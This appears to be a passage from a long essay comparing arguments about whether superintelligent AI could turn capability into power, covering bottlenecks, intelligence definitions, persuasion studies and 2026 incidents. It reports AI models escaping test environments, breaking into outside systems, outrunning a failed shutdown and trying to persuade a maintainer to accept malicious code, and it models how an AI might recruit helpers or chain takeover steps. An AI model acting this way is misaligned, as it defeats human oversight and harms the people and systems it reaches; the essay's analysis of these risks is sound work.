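An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people finishes the four years of thinking in about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years. Thinking a million times faster than people saves only another two weeks. However fast the AI thinks, it can't make the whole project more than about 1.7 times as fast.

In January 2020, the drug company Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, so a faster designer would have saved two days at most. American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, after a trial in about 30,000 people.

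A superintelligence could shorten the usual schedule by running trials in parallel, though. Suppose the six years consist of six one-year trials. If none depends on the others, the AI can run them all at once and finish in a year. But scientists usually design each trial using the results of the last one. If each trial can turn out in four ways, and each result calls for a different next trial, the AI has to prepare for every possible sequence of results to run them all at once.

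| How the AI runs the six rounds | Trials needed | Time spent on trials |
|---|---|---|
| One round at a time | 6 | 6 years |
| Two rounds at a time | 15 | 3 years |
| Three rounds at a time | 42 | 2 years |
| All six rounds at once | 1,365 | 1 year |

Halving the time adds fairly little to the number of trials, but cutting it to one year multiplies that number by more than 200. An AI with few resources wouldn't have the laboratories, staff and money to run that many. During the pandemic, governments spent more to save time in a similar way, by paying companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

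Better thinking could also reduce the number of trials. If the AI could predict four of the six results confidently enough to skip those trials, it would need only two years. Engineers already replace many physical tests of aircraft with simulations. But the human body is much harder to simulate, and researchers would have to check the AI's predictions against reality before relying on them. A trial that measures how well a drug works after a year takes at least a year.

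The bottleneck argument is weakest if the AI can choose a different project. An AI that wants money or influence can write software, trade or persuade people, and none of these requires six years of trials. If it wants weapons, it can try to take over ones that people have already tested. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent and deploy nanobots within days, but they don't show that every route to power is slow. The quicker routes have different obstacles, mainly the people who own and guard what an AI would want.

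### Why don't Fields Medalists rule the world?

John Lawrence Aspden, like Kosoy, objected to Aaronson's comparison with high school because charisma and leadership also come from the brain. Aaronson asked why, in that case, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, don't rule the world. If whatever makes people rich and powerful also counts as intelligence, he said, we might as well drop the word and talk about the ability to gain wealth and power. Kosoy answered that in discussions of AI risk, "intelligence" has always meant the cognitive ability to attain goals, whatever they are. She said this was essentially the definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. In simplified form, their measure is

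intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of (weight of the environment × the reward the agent can expect there)

An environment is any situation that a computer program could describe, in which an agent acts and receives rewards. Simpler environments get more weight.

This is a reasonable definition, but it can't settle the argument about power. An agent with a very high total can still fail completely in some environments. Even a perfect agent can't reach a goal that lies outside the sealed room it is in. Suppose one AI has a laboratory and loyal staff, and an identical AI has a rented computer and $1,000. They are equally intelligent, and each might do about as well as anything could in its position. But the power claim is about how much anything could do with a rented computer and $1,000, which the definition doesn't measure.

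Reserving the word "superintelligence" for an AI that could take over the world from a rented computer would leave open whether such an AI is possible. A LessWrong post, *Disentangling competence and intelligence*, proposes calling what Legg and Hutter measure "general competence". That would reduce the confusion, but it would not establish how much a competent AI could achieve without resources.

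Intelligence is still a useful concept. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Alexander argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that other everyday concepts do. The fuzziness matters more when people infer a specific skill from general brilliance. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. Such an AI could match Fields Medalists long before it matched successful politicians.

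Fields Medalists are also weak evidence for Aaronson's side, because few of them seem to want to rule anything. Christopher David King joked that ruling the world is a full-time job that would leave no time for mathematics. Cristóbal Camarero pointed out that the medalists may be very good at only a few specific things, and asked when someone would develop "AlphaManipulator". A better test would measure how much intelligence helps people who do seek power.

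### How much does being smarter help?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace saw no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence eventually beats any advantage in starting resources. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

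Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, and Ben Edelman made a similar argument in their November 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, which placed them in Aaronson's Reform camp. They used data on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score in several occupations was above the general average.

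| Occupation | Score above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The people in charge scored well above average but below the doctors. Barak and Edelman argued that leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average, if leadership depended mainly on fast information processing, which they consider AI's main advantage.

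The same figures suggest that intelligence does help somewhat, since the heads of large companies scored about twice as far above average as the heads of small ones. Medical schools choose students largely by academic ability, while voters and company boards also look for other things. Ambition, family connections and luck could largely explain who reaches the top, even if a cleverer leader would do a better job.

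The main Orthodox reply is that people are too similar to each other for these comparisons to tell us much. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson expected Yudkowsky to say that the gap between Évariste Galois, a mathematical prodigy, and an average school bully is microscopic compared with the gap between a superintelligence and Galois. Grace had already answered this by noting that in chess, roughly 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, a gap so large that the stronger player would practically never lose. So the human range can be wide, at least in some skills, without the most skilled people running the world.

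But a superintelligence would be far outside that range, so data from inside it can't show whether returns to intelligence stay low. Elephants and gnats also want different things, so the elephant has little reason to use its intelligence against the gnat. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas better fits an AI competing with people for land and energy.

Both essays argue that humans owe this success mostly to shared knowledge. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might spend all day fetching water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Barak and Edelman think the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes was that Newton had more earlier discoveries to build on. Both essays seem right about the history, but AI could also benefit from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. It learns from much of what humanity has written, and many copies can share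 what they discover.

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about manipulation. They compared it to trying to persuade a dog to give up a bone, where being much cleverer than the dog helps surprisingly little. But people do get bones from dogs, often by offering something better, and they also decide where dogs live, what they eat and whether they breed. The example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee winning a particular argument, but it is an odd choice when the question is who ends up in control.

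### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman's central argument is that the distant future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much with long-range planning. They therefore doubted that AI would gain much of an advantage at running a company or a country, though they expected it to surpass people in many fields, including hacking, software engineering and at least parts of science.

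Powerful computers predict the next few days' weather much better than simple rules do, but their advantage shrinks for longer forecasts. Weather is chaotic, so small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the errors double every week. Measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately then extends a useful forecast by one week, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by only about ten weeks. If politics and business behave like this, a superintelligence's ten-year plan might be little better than a capable human's.

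Barak and Edelman also argued that an AI would have to beat humans who had AI tools of their own. These would include "short-term AI", which does work that people can judge on its own merits, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. A long-term AI would pursue strategies that take years to produce results. Barak and Edelman imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI. In their view, for AI to take control of the world, systems with long-term goals would have to be far more powerful than people with short-term AI, and they saw little evidence for that.

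Chaos does limit forecasting, but an AI may not need long forecasts to gain power. A gambler who wins 52% of even bets can't predict the next one, but has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. Similarly, an AI that made slightly better decisions every day and adjusted its plans as events unfolded could build a large advantage without forecasting ten years ahead. It would need enough money to survive its early losses, so starting resources would still matter.

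A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a significant advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no such strategy exists. This overstates their claim a little, since they said only that the evidence was against it, but a general tendency towards diminishing returns does allow exceptions. Another reader rejected their division of jobs, arguing that mathematicians can follow a research programme for decades, while many chief executives focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. If so, the Swedish scores are weaker evidence about long-range planning than Barak and Edelman thought.

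Chess offers a discouraging precedent for people competing with the help of AI tools. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman acknowledged that teams of humans and computers consistently beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that major tournaments for such teams seemed to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the human had become superfluous. Business is much messier than chess, so people may remain useful there for longer. They would also need to trust their tools. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) points out that AI can't defend people against other AI if the systems on both sides have goals that conflict with those people's goals.

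Barak and Edelman gave a technical reason to expect most AI to remain short-term. In reinforcement learning, a system rewarded only at the end of a long task rarely receives useful feedback. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time and a 500-step task less than once in a hundred billion attempts. Developers can avoid much of this problem by rewarding progress along the way or letting the system correct its mistakes.

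In 2022, reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly in games and other simple settings. By 2026, it was central to models that solved hard mathematical problems and wrote software, and the best models were completing much longer tasks in METR's tests. This progress counts against Barak and Edelman's expectation of a fairly short useful horizon, although the models' weakness at work requiring judgement fits their distinction well.

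### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of the Orthodox picture than Aaronson does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its main effects on society to take decades. They are outside Aaronson's Reform camp because they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. But their argument about power doesn't depend on either judgement.

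Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters about AI is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans became more powerful by mastering tools, without needing better brains, and AI can extend human power in the same way. A more capable AI doesn't automatically become more powerful itself, because people decide where to use it and what it may do. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the superintelligence view assumes growing capability leads more or less inevitably to power, so it concentrates on keeping control of powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions and regulation to limit the power that people give AI in the first place.

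They also think the world limits how quickly AI can learn to do consequential tasks. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies had to make them safer before letting them collect data on more difficult roads. Institutions are often slow for good reason. An AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

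Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. He mocked the claim that superintelligence is incoherent by citing a 2017 paper that uses the same sort of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. This answers the coherence objection well but doesn't address power, since a jumbo jet is much bigger than its pilot and still goes where the pilot steers it.

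Alexander's reply about learning speed is more relevant. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the two decades that self-driving cars needed. He thought the difference was probably that people learn more from each example, and he saw no reason why AI couldn't catch up or do better. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles wasn't sure. Learners somehow make the right counterintuitive movements without instruction, perhaps because evolution has already given them most of the skill. Even so, future AI could also bring skills from earlier training to a new task, and so need fewer trials.

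Alexander also argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve an official system, but in a study he cited, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He thought the most important adopters were AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. That is a serious gap in an argument about power, because armed forces control most of the world's weapons and fear falling behind their rivals.

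Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought chance made these tasks so uncertain that skilled people were already close to the best possible performance. Alexander agreed that such limits exist but saw no reason for them to lie at the human level. Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" surpassed the best forecasters of the 1980s, then improved further by working in teams with better software.

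In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander's critique "mostly talks past us". They said they had never meant that human ability is fixed by biology. People improve as their tools and data improve, so better AI can raise the performance of the humans it competes with. This is quite a good answer to Alexander's history of forecasting, since the improvements he described all came from people with better methods. But people might still stop adding anything once the AI was better than they were, as eventually happened in chess.

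They also disputed the evidence of rapid adoption. An American Medical Association survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included harmless tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures support their view of hospitals, but are weak evidence of how AI companies and armies behave.

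Narayanan and Kapoor argued that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI couldn't remove them by improving itself. This is their best reply to the Orthodox, and it is true of limits such as the time a drug trial takes. But many of the external limits they meant are rules and habits that people can change. A government worried about a rival can waive a safety rule, and a company can remove a human check to save money. Alexander expected a superintelligence to encourage such changes by influencing the bureaucracies that enforce the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor described their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

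Kapoor and Eli Lifland, one of Alexander's co-authors on *AI 2027*, had debated this in May 2025. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI and checking its work. Lifland thought this stage would be brief, because AI would become better than people at monitoring AI and take over that job too.

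## What has AI been able to do in the world so far?

Before 2026, the argument about power relied mostly on history, chess and thought experiments, but there is now some direct evidence. During 2026, AI systems out-argued champion debaters, found huge numbers of software flaws and got out of test environments at two leading companies. None was a superintelligence, but they did early versions of things the AI in the Orthodox stories does well.

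### Persuasion

Kokotajlo suspected that he and Aaronson disagreed mainly about how hard it would be for an AI to win human allies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that measured a narrower version of that skill. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In most of the experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated the statement again.

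The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, canvassers and AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by 21 pence.

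AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very closely, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Writing this much is a less mysterious ability than the charisma of a fictional superintelligence, but an AI company can supply almost any amount of such text.

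Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's influence on the people the researchers could contact again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

These experiments also paid people to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without paying people to listen. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation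 at the end, which moved support by 21 points.

The 1-point change could easily be chance. A more sensitive scale did detect a small effect, of 0.034 standard deviations, against 0.36 for the open conversation. Part of this tenfold gap arose because the covert arguments reached so few people. The instruction raised the share of users who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people it reached:

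0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Reaching everybody would therefore only have doubled the effect, and the open conversation would still have been about five times as powerful. Velez and colleagues think a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. They chose a topic that comes up easily, and when there were too few openings, they added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

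Real campaigns had the same trouble getting people's attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million people would produce 17,000 replies and at most 3,400 long conversations. Tadepalli adds that Republican groups bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about AI persuasion, because many other things affect an election and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with a chatbot.

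AI has done very well outside the laboratory in at least one case. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. Accounts run by the older model GPT-4o did better than about 98% of human users. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim, but a hostile AI would presumably lie too. The members had come looking for arguments, so the accounts did not have to compete for their attention. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional.

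The evidence on mass opinion favours the Reform camp. AI is extremely good at arguing with people who are willing to listen, but this has not yet given it much influence over everybody else. But an AI seeking allies might need only a few people with the right access, not a whole country, and it could keep asking until somebody agreed.

Suppose that each person it approaches has a probability *p* of helping and a probability *q* of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. The probability that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

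*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

Suppose an AI asks people for help one at a time until someone either helps or reports it. If 1% of people would help and 1% would report it, the AI has an even chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. If 10% would report it, its chance falls to about 9%. Experiments on political opinions don't measure either percentage, and they don't cover bribery, blackmail or pretending to be somebody's boss.

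A case closer to the Orthodox worry came up in AISI's own testing. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) reports that a model trying to solve a security challenge that summer went beyond what its testers had allowed. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of some open-source software to accept malicious code. Other programs often build on open-source software, so one maintainer's decision can affect a great many computers. The model chose a useful target and a suitable method, though nobody had asked it to persuade people.

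### Software flaws

AI's capabilities have grown most visibly in computer security. More than 100,000 new software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

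The low share fits the Reform view. Most flaws are in obscure programs or are hard to exploit, and a criminal who wants to break into a company needs only one or two that work there. Finding twice as many flaws therefore doesn't make the criminal twice as powerful.

Although the share stayed at 1.4%, attackers used roughly twice as many flaws as the year before because the total grew. They used 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The count may still rise as attackers get to the most recent discoveries, and it leaves out any flaws they have found and kept to themselves.

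Bottlenecks slow down defenders too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's AI marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Somebody has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Large companies can do this faster than a small project with one unpaid maintainer. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

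Aaronson's bottlenecks were obstacles to an AI that wants to build something, but here the slow human step helps the AI by leaving systems open to attack for longer. This modestly supports the Orthodox camp, and the support could become much stronger. Today's 1.4% partly reflects how much time human criminals have and what they think is worth stealing. An AI with thousands of copies could examine every flaw on the list and combine several minor ones. In November, after several weeks of software outages, *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) included the possibility of an AI-driven security catastrophe.

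### Agents that got out

AI companies train and test their models in closed environments meant to keep the models away from other people's computers. Several of these environments failed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, and about 700 of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered another case from that summer, in which a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

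OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*). The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

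OpenAI has since removed some of the opportunity. In October it announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a month later, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

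How much that improvement matters depends on how fast the AI works. Greenblatt's factors for speed, coordination and switching between models multiply to 20, leaving out the factor for working around the clock, which doesn't matter over a few hours. An AI with those advantages would do about 50 hours of an expert's work in two and a half hours, and about 12 minutes' worth in 35 seconds. In two and a half hours, a thousand copies would do 50,000 hours of work, which would take one person working full-time about 25 years. But the 35 seconds don't include the wait for a person or a system to give the order, and in September up to 15 minutes passed before the alarm.

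These incidents are good evidence for part of the Orthodox case. Yudkowsky has long argued that capable AI would get around the barriers people put in its way, and some of the best-funded technology companies in the world built the barriers in these incidents. The models are also getting better at this kind of work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's safety rules.

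Escaping a test environment is still far from taking over. The agents reached other computers, but other people owned those computers and could disconnect them. The September model lost its access within hours, and its makers changed how they train its successors. Aaronson expected clumsy attempts at deception to come before successful ones, and a series of escapes that people noticed roughly fits that prediction if it is extended to hacking.

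An agent that escaped unnoticed wouldn't be on this list of incidents, so the known cases are a minimum. They are most reassuring if monitoring catches nearly every attempt, and outsiders can't yet judge whether it does. The European Commission's AI Office found the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both companies for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was assessing their replies and might open formal investigations that month.

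### Laboratories and drug trials

The Reform camp's case is strongest in the physical world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from the best AI models of mid-2025, and the others didn't. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Even when an AI describes a procedure perfectly, the experiment can still fail if the person doing it has no hands-on experience.

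The trial is weaker evidence about later models, which are considerably more capable. With 153 people, it could also have missed a moderate benefit. An AI with money could hire experienced technicians, as many companies do, instead of teaching beginners. So the result is evidence against scenarios in which an AI teaches an untrained helper to do laboratory work, but much weaker evidence against those in which it pays a professional laboratory.

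OpenAI tried something closer to the second kind. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialised biology software. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Laboratory tests found signs that some designs attached to the intended molecules, for all five targets in the study. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

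A success rate of 11% is very useful to somebody with a laboratory. If each design has an independent 11% chance, the probability that at least one of *n* designs works is

1 − 0.89^*n*

With 20 designs, the chance that at least one works is about 90%. A team could order a few dozen and keep the one that worked. But an 11% success rate would be hopeless for an AI that had to get everything right without testing. If a molecular machine needed ten new proteins, each with an 11% chance of working, the chance that all ten would work on the first try would be about one in four billion.

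Yudkowsky's laboratory story needs something like the version without testing. A superintelligence would have a better success rate than GPT-6.2, but even at 90% per protein, all ten would work only about 35% of the time, and that figure leaves out whether they would work together. Reaching that rate would require much better predictions of how molecules behave, and as of 2026 there is little evidence about how far thinking alone can improve those predictions. For now, AI produces designs and people test them, as Aaronson expected.

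Medicine takes longer still. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. In September 2026 Insilico gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that usually comes last before regulators decide on a drug. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). A better AI might have found the drug sooner, but researchers would still have to wait to see how patients' lungs change.

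The delay in testing and approving medicines is a clear case of a bottleneck that intelligence doesn't remove, which favours Reform. But much of that delay exists because people want medicines to be safe. An AI that wanted to cause harm wouldn't seek approval or worry about side effects. It would still need to test its weapon, which would take time, materials and a place where nobody was watching.

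### Handing over the keys

In his list of practical requirements, Aaronson assumes that an AI would have to gain access to the world, whereas Kokotajlo expected people to give it that access. In this respect, the consumer market of late 2026 looks much more like Kokotajlo's forecast.

Meta and OpenAI both sell personal agents, AI systems that carry out errands for their users. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about one person in forty. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, without waiting for an instruction each time. In early December, OpenAI opened them to anyone paying $20 a month,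 according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

These people wanted help with their shopping and their inboxes, and nobody had to trick them into giving an AI permissions that many would hesitate to give a new assistant. Meta's figure counts accounts, so it doesn't show how many users let Muse spend money or write to their friends. But it shows how quickly a company can find willing customers, and Aaronson's argument gives no reason to rule out businesses and governments giving AI similar permissions over more important systems.

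Each agent's access is also limited to one person's bank balance and contacts, and its owner can disconnect it. Banks look for unusual payments. If a hostile model took control of 10 million agents and spent $100 through each, it would have a billion dollars' worth of spending, but 10 million people would have a reason to complain on the same day. To keep its access, it would have to use the accounts in small ways that looked like ordinary errands. It would therefore do better to act gradually than to seize power suddenly, which is closer to Sable's quiet work through unwitting humans than to the nanobots.

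The evidence so far suggests that an AI can get started more easily than Aaronson's list implies. It doesn't show that an AI could go from running errands to controlling anything people would fight to keep. An AI's access also grows over years of habitual use, and it becomes harder to revoke once businesses have dismissed the people who used to do the work. Kosoy's scenario of a gradual handover requires only that this trend continue.

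### Why revenue might lag behind capability

If AI were turning capability into power, we might expect to see it in AI companies' revenue. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Revenue growth was slowing by the autumn, even though METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Patel raised this mismatch with Christiano in their November interview.

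A company's revenue growth can slow simply because of its size, even if it is improving its product faster than ever. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If $100 billion grew tenfold twice more, it would reach $10 trillion, roughly a third of the American economy.

The improvement may also be less general than the headline figure suggests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to a factor of 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Customers pay for plenty of work that has no clear answer.

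Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this difference using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in that work with the length that people infer from benchmark scores. The benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the benchmarks implied that an AI could reliably do tasks that take a person 40 hours, it could reliably do only tasks of about an hour in OpenAI's real work. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

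A third possibility is that customers haven't had access to the best models. Lee and Thompson point out that the leading companies keep their most capable systems for internal use, including building better AI. Chips used for research can't serve customers at the same time. Competition can also reduce revenue by lowering prices. If the price of a task halves and customers buy 50% more, AI does more work but revenue falls by a quarter.

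These explanations favour different camps. If most work is too messy for AI, or if companies need years to reorganise around it, the obstacles to using capable AI are the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If AI companies are holding back their best systems to speed up research, slow revenue growth is compatible with an approaching intelligence explosion, which fits the Orthodox view.

Naam's data help to separate the two explanations. Staff at OpenAI and Google have better access to advanced models than ordinary customers, and they don't need to buy a subscription. If AI can reliably do only short tasks even at these companies, secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The comparison isn't exact, because it sets an extrapolation from one group of tasks against measurements from another, and because staff may give AI short jobs out of habit. But it is a reason to think that messy work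 is holding back some of AI's economic influence, which supports the Reform view.

### What a more capable AI would change

If taking power required ten independent and equally hard steps, such as escaping unnoticed, earning money, recruiting helpers and securing a supply of chips, an AI's chance of completing all ten would rise very steeply with its chance of completing each one.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
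|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

An AI in the top row would fail almost every time, and people who watched it fail for years could reasonably conclude that takeovers don't work. Yet a system that did each step as well as a competent professional might be in the third row, and one that seldom made mistakes would be in the fourth. An Orthodox reader can accept everything the Reform camp says about 2026 and still expect a superintelligence to succeed, because the record of weak systems is poor evidence of what a strong one can do.

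The evidence from 2026 suggests that better thinking doesn't improve every step, although the table assumes it does. AI quickly got better at hacking and arguing as models became more capable. But the share of voters who answer a text message and the length of a drug trial depend much more on other people and on biology than on the model's abilities. If one of the ten steps requires people to leave an AI connected after they become suspicious, and they do so only 10% of the time, the AI's chance of completing all ten can't exceed 10%, however well it does the other nine.

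A superintelligence might replace that step with another. It might avoid suspicion, or make itself so useful that people leave it connected anyway. Evidence from today's systems can't settle the part of the power claim about whether every route contains at least one step of this kind, because those systems haven't been good enough at the other steps to reach it. There may be little time to gather more evidence. Christiano told Patel that if companies didn't slow down, there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

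## Whose predictions have held up?

Christiano's one-in-three estimate combines two forecasts. AI would have to reach roughly human level soon and then get far beyond it before the year was out. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. Most of the evidence so far is about when AI will reach human level, because no AI has yet gone from there to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Aaronson argued about when superhuman AI would arrive in a 2009 conversation recorded for the website Bloggingheads. According to Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), a Chinese article about Aaronson's change of mind, Aaronson accepted that no scientific principle ruled out superhuman AI, but as far as he knew, it might be a thousand years away, or several thousand. Yudkowsky thought it might come fairly soon. Seventeen years later, Aaronson wrote that the Singularity had started. Yudkowsky was closer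 on when AI would arrive, but his predictions about how it would arrive have held up less well.

### Yudkowsky's sudden jump

In December 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was likely at some point to make a fast, local leap in ability. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours and "local" to mean that one project would get far ahead of all the others. In the most dramatic version, an obscure "seed AI" improves itself for days or months and becomes superintelligent before anyone has seen anything comparable.

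AI hasn't taken off suddenly so far. Companies released one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, and very large numbers of people used them. The most impressive results also took resources that no hidden project would have. Aaronson says OpenAI used at least $15 million worth of computing power on a single mathematical problem.

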